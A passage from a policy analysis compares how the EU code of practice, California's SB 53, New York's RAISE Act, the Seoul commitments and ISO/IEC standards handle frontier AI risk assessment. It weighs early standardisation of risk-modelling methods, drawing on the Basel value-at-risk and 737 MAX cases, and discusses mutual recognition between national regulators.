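The code is voluntary. Signing and following it does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. But the Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce major risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

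California's SB 53 law covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This sets a clear minimum severity, but "material" leaves the required likelihood undefined. The definition also excludes damage that accumulates across separate incidents. For example, a thousand ransomware attacks costing $1.2 million each would do $1.2 billion of damage, but none would qualify.

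Large developers in California must publish a framework that describes their approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. The law requires them to follow the framework but lets them choose its method. This could discourage precision, because a developer is less likely to break a vague promise than an exact one. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so a good global standard could influence practice in California without a new law.

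New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, and lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to bring the two closer. Developers must have a framework and review it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version dropped a requirement for outside audits and lowered the fines. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office will be able to make rules. Those rules may fill in some of the details that the law leaves open.

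At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to assess severe risks from their most advanced models and to set thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable. These commitments are voluntary, and Jackson and colleagues note that they largely leave the method undefined.

The resulting company frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. Developers also increasingly assess how much risk a model adds compared with something else, such as an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can hide a gradual increase in risk. If a rule allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the one before, the risk could reach about 2.6 times its original level after ten models, even if every developer follows the rule. A standard could prevent this by fixing a baseline, such as the world without the AI models in question, though that baseline becomes harder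 to estimate every year.

The main ISO/IEC standards for AI are 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk, and 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these mainly address AI built for narrow purposes. IEC 31010 describes general techniques for assessing risk and for deciding how much an organisation can bear. None of the three sets a tolerated level of risk for society. A certificate under 42001 is useful evidence that a developer has a management process, but it doesn't show that the developer's AI model is safe.

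| | Method for risk modelling | Who sets the limit on risk | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | "State of the art", with no method named | Developer, with reasons | Voluntary, but developers can use it to help show compliance with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Developer chooses | Developer | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer chooses, subject to any new state rules | Developer | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
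| Seoul commitments | Developer chooses | Developer | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC standards | General processes and techniques | Organisation | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |

### The case for and against standardising early

Without standards, governments cannot tell whether one AI model is riskier than another, or add up the risks from different developers. Comparable results would also show which methods work best. A developer that has to use a common method can't choose the one that gives the lowest estimate. Laws already require risk assessments, so developers are choosing methods now. Waiting for the science to mature would let whatever they choose become normal practice.

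A weak method can become hard to remove once it is part of a standard. In 1996, the Basel Committee let banks use value-at-risk to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. This measure doesn't show how much a bank loses on its worst days. Two banks can both have a value-at-risk of $1m at 95%, even if one loses an average of $2m on its worst 5% of days and the other loses $50m. Academics explained this weakness in the 1990s, but the committee did not agree to replace the measure until 2016. Some large economies were still postponing the change years later. By then banks had built their software, staff training and reports around the old measure.

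A poor standard for AI could do the same. If regulators had required every developer in 2025 to calculate cyber risk from Cybench scores, the method would have become useless once the best AI models solved nearly all the tasks. Every developer would also have made the same mistakes, which is more dangerous than developers using a mix of good and bad methods.

Global standards could fix the vocabulary and reporting format early with little harm, because modellers can report new methods in the same format. Minimum rules on evidence, such as publishing the main assumptions and the number of experts who took part, also seem worthwhile. It would be better to leave the modelling procedure open for now. Developers could explain the method they chose and run it on one shared scenario, to show how much the choice of method affects the results.

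Any standard will need regular revision. The experts behind the EU code's safety rules suggested a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time at the recent pace of AI progress. A standard could give each technical requirement an expiry date, so that the requirement stays in force only if somebody can still defend it. This would create extra work for developers and regulators, who might renew old rules without much thought.

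The EU code may become the global standard by default, because large developers often prefer to follow one set of rules everywhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code could indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide. But countries outside the EU had no vote on it, and the many developing countries outside discussions on AI governance would have even less influence on a European standard than on a UN one.

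### Accepting each other's rules

Countries could instead keep their own rules and accept each other's risk assessments, an arrangement called mutual recognition. A developer would prepare one assessment for its home regulator, and other countries would accept it if they considered the home country's rules equivalent to their own. Two countries could start the arrangement, and others could join later. It would save work for smaller regulators, which could not assess every AI model themselves.

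American state laws already recognise equivalent rules in a limited way. California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. New York's regulator will have a similar power, according to Davis Polk. Neither provision covers risk modelling, where equivalence is harder to judge because two ways of estimating the chance of a cyberattack are harder to compare than two reporting deadlines.

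Mutual recognition depends on trust, as aviation shows. American and European regulators normally accept much of each other's work when they approve aircraft. But after the second 737 MAX crash, European regulators closed their airspace to the plane a day before the Americans grounded it, and did their own review and test flights before letting it return. They could do this because they had kept enough experts to check another regulator's work. A country that gives up its own expertise to save money would have to accept whatever its partner decides.

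Developers might also move to the country with the weakest rules and use its approval everywhere else. Governments could reduce this risk by recognising each other's evidence and estimates while setting their own limits on acceptable risk. If an American assessment put a model's yearly risk at 1 in 200,000, for example, Britain could accept the figure and still refuse to allow the model on its market. The two countries would need the same vocabulary and reporting format, so mutual recognition reduces the need for a global standard but doesn't remove it.

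Britain's refusal would protect it only partly, because criminals could still use the AI model from abroad to attack British hospitals. Mutual recognition also wouldn't keep the combined risk below any particular level. Someone would still have to add up the national figures, allow for shared components, and tell governments the total. A shared body could do this even if its members never agreed on how much risk to tolerate.
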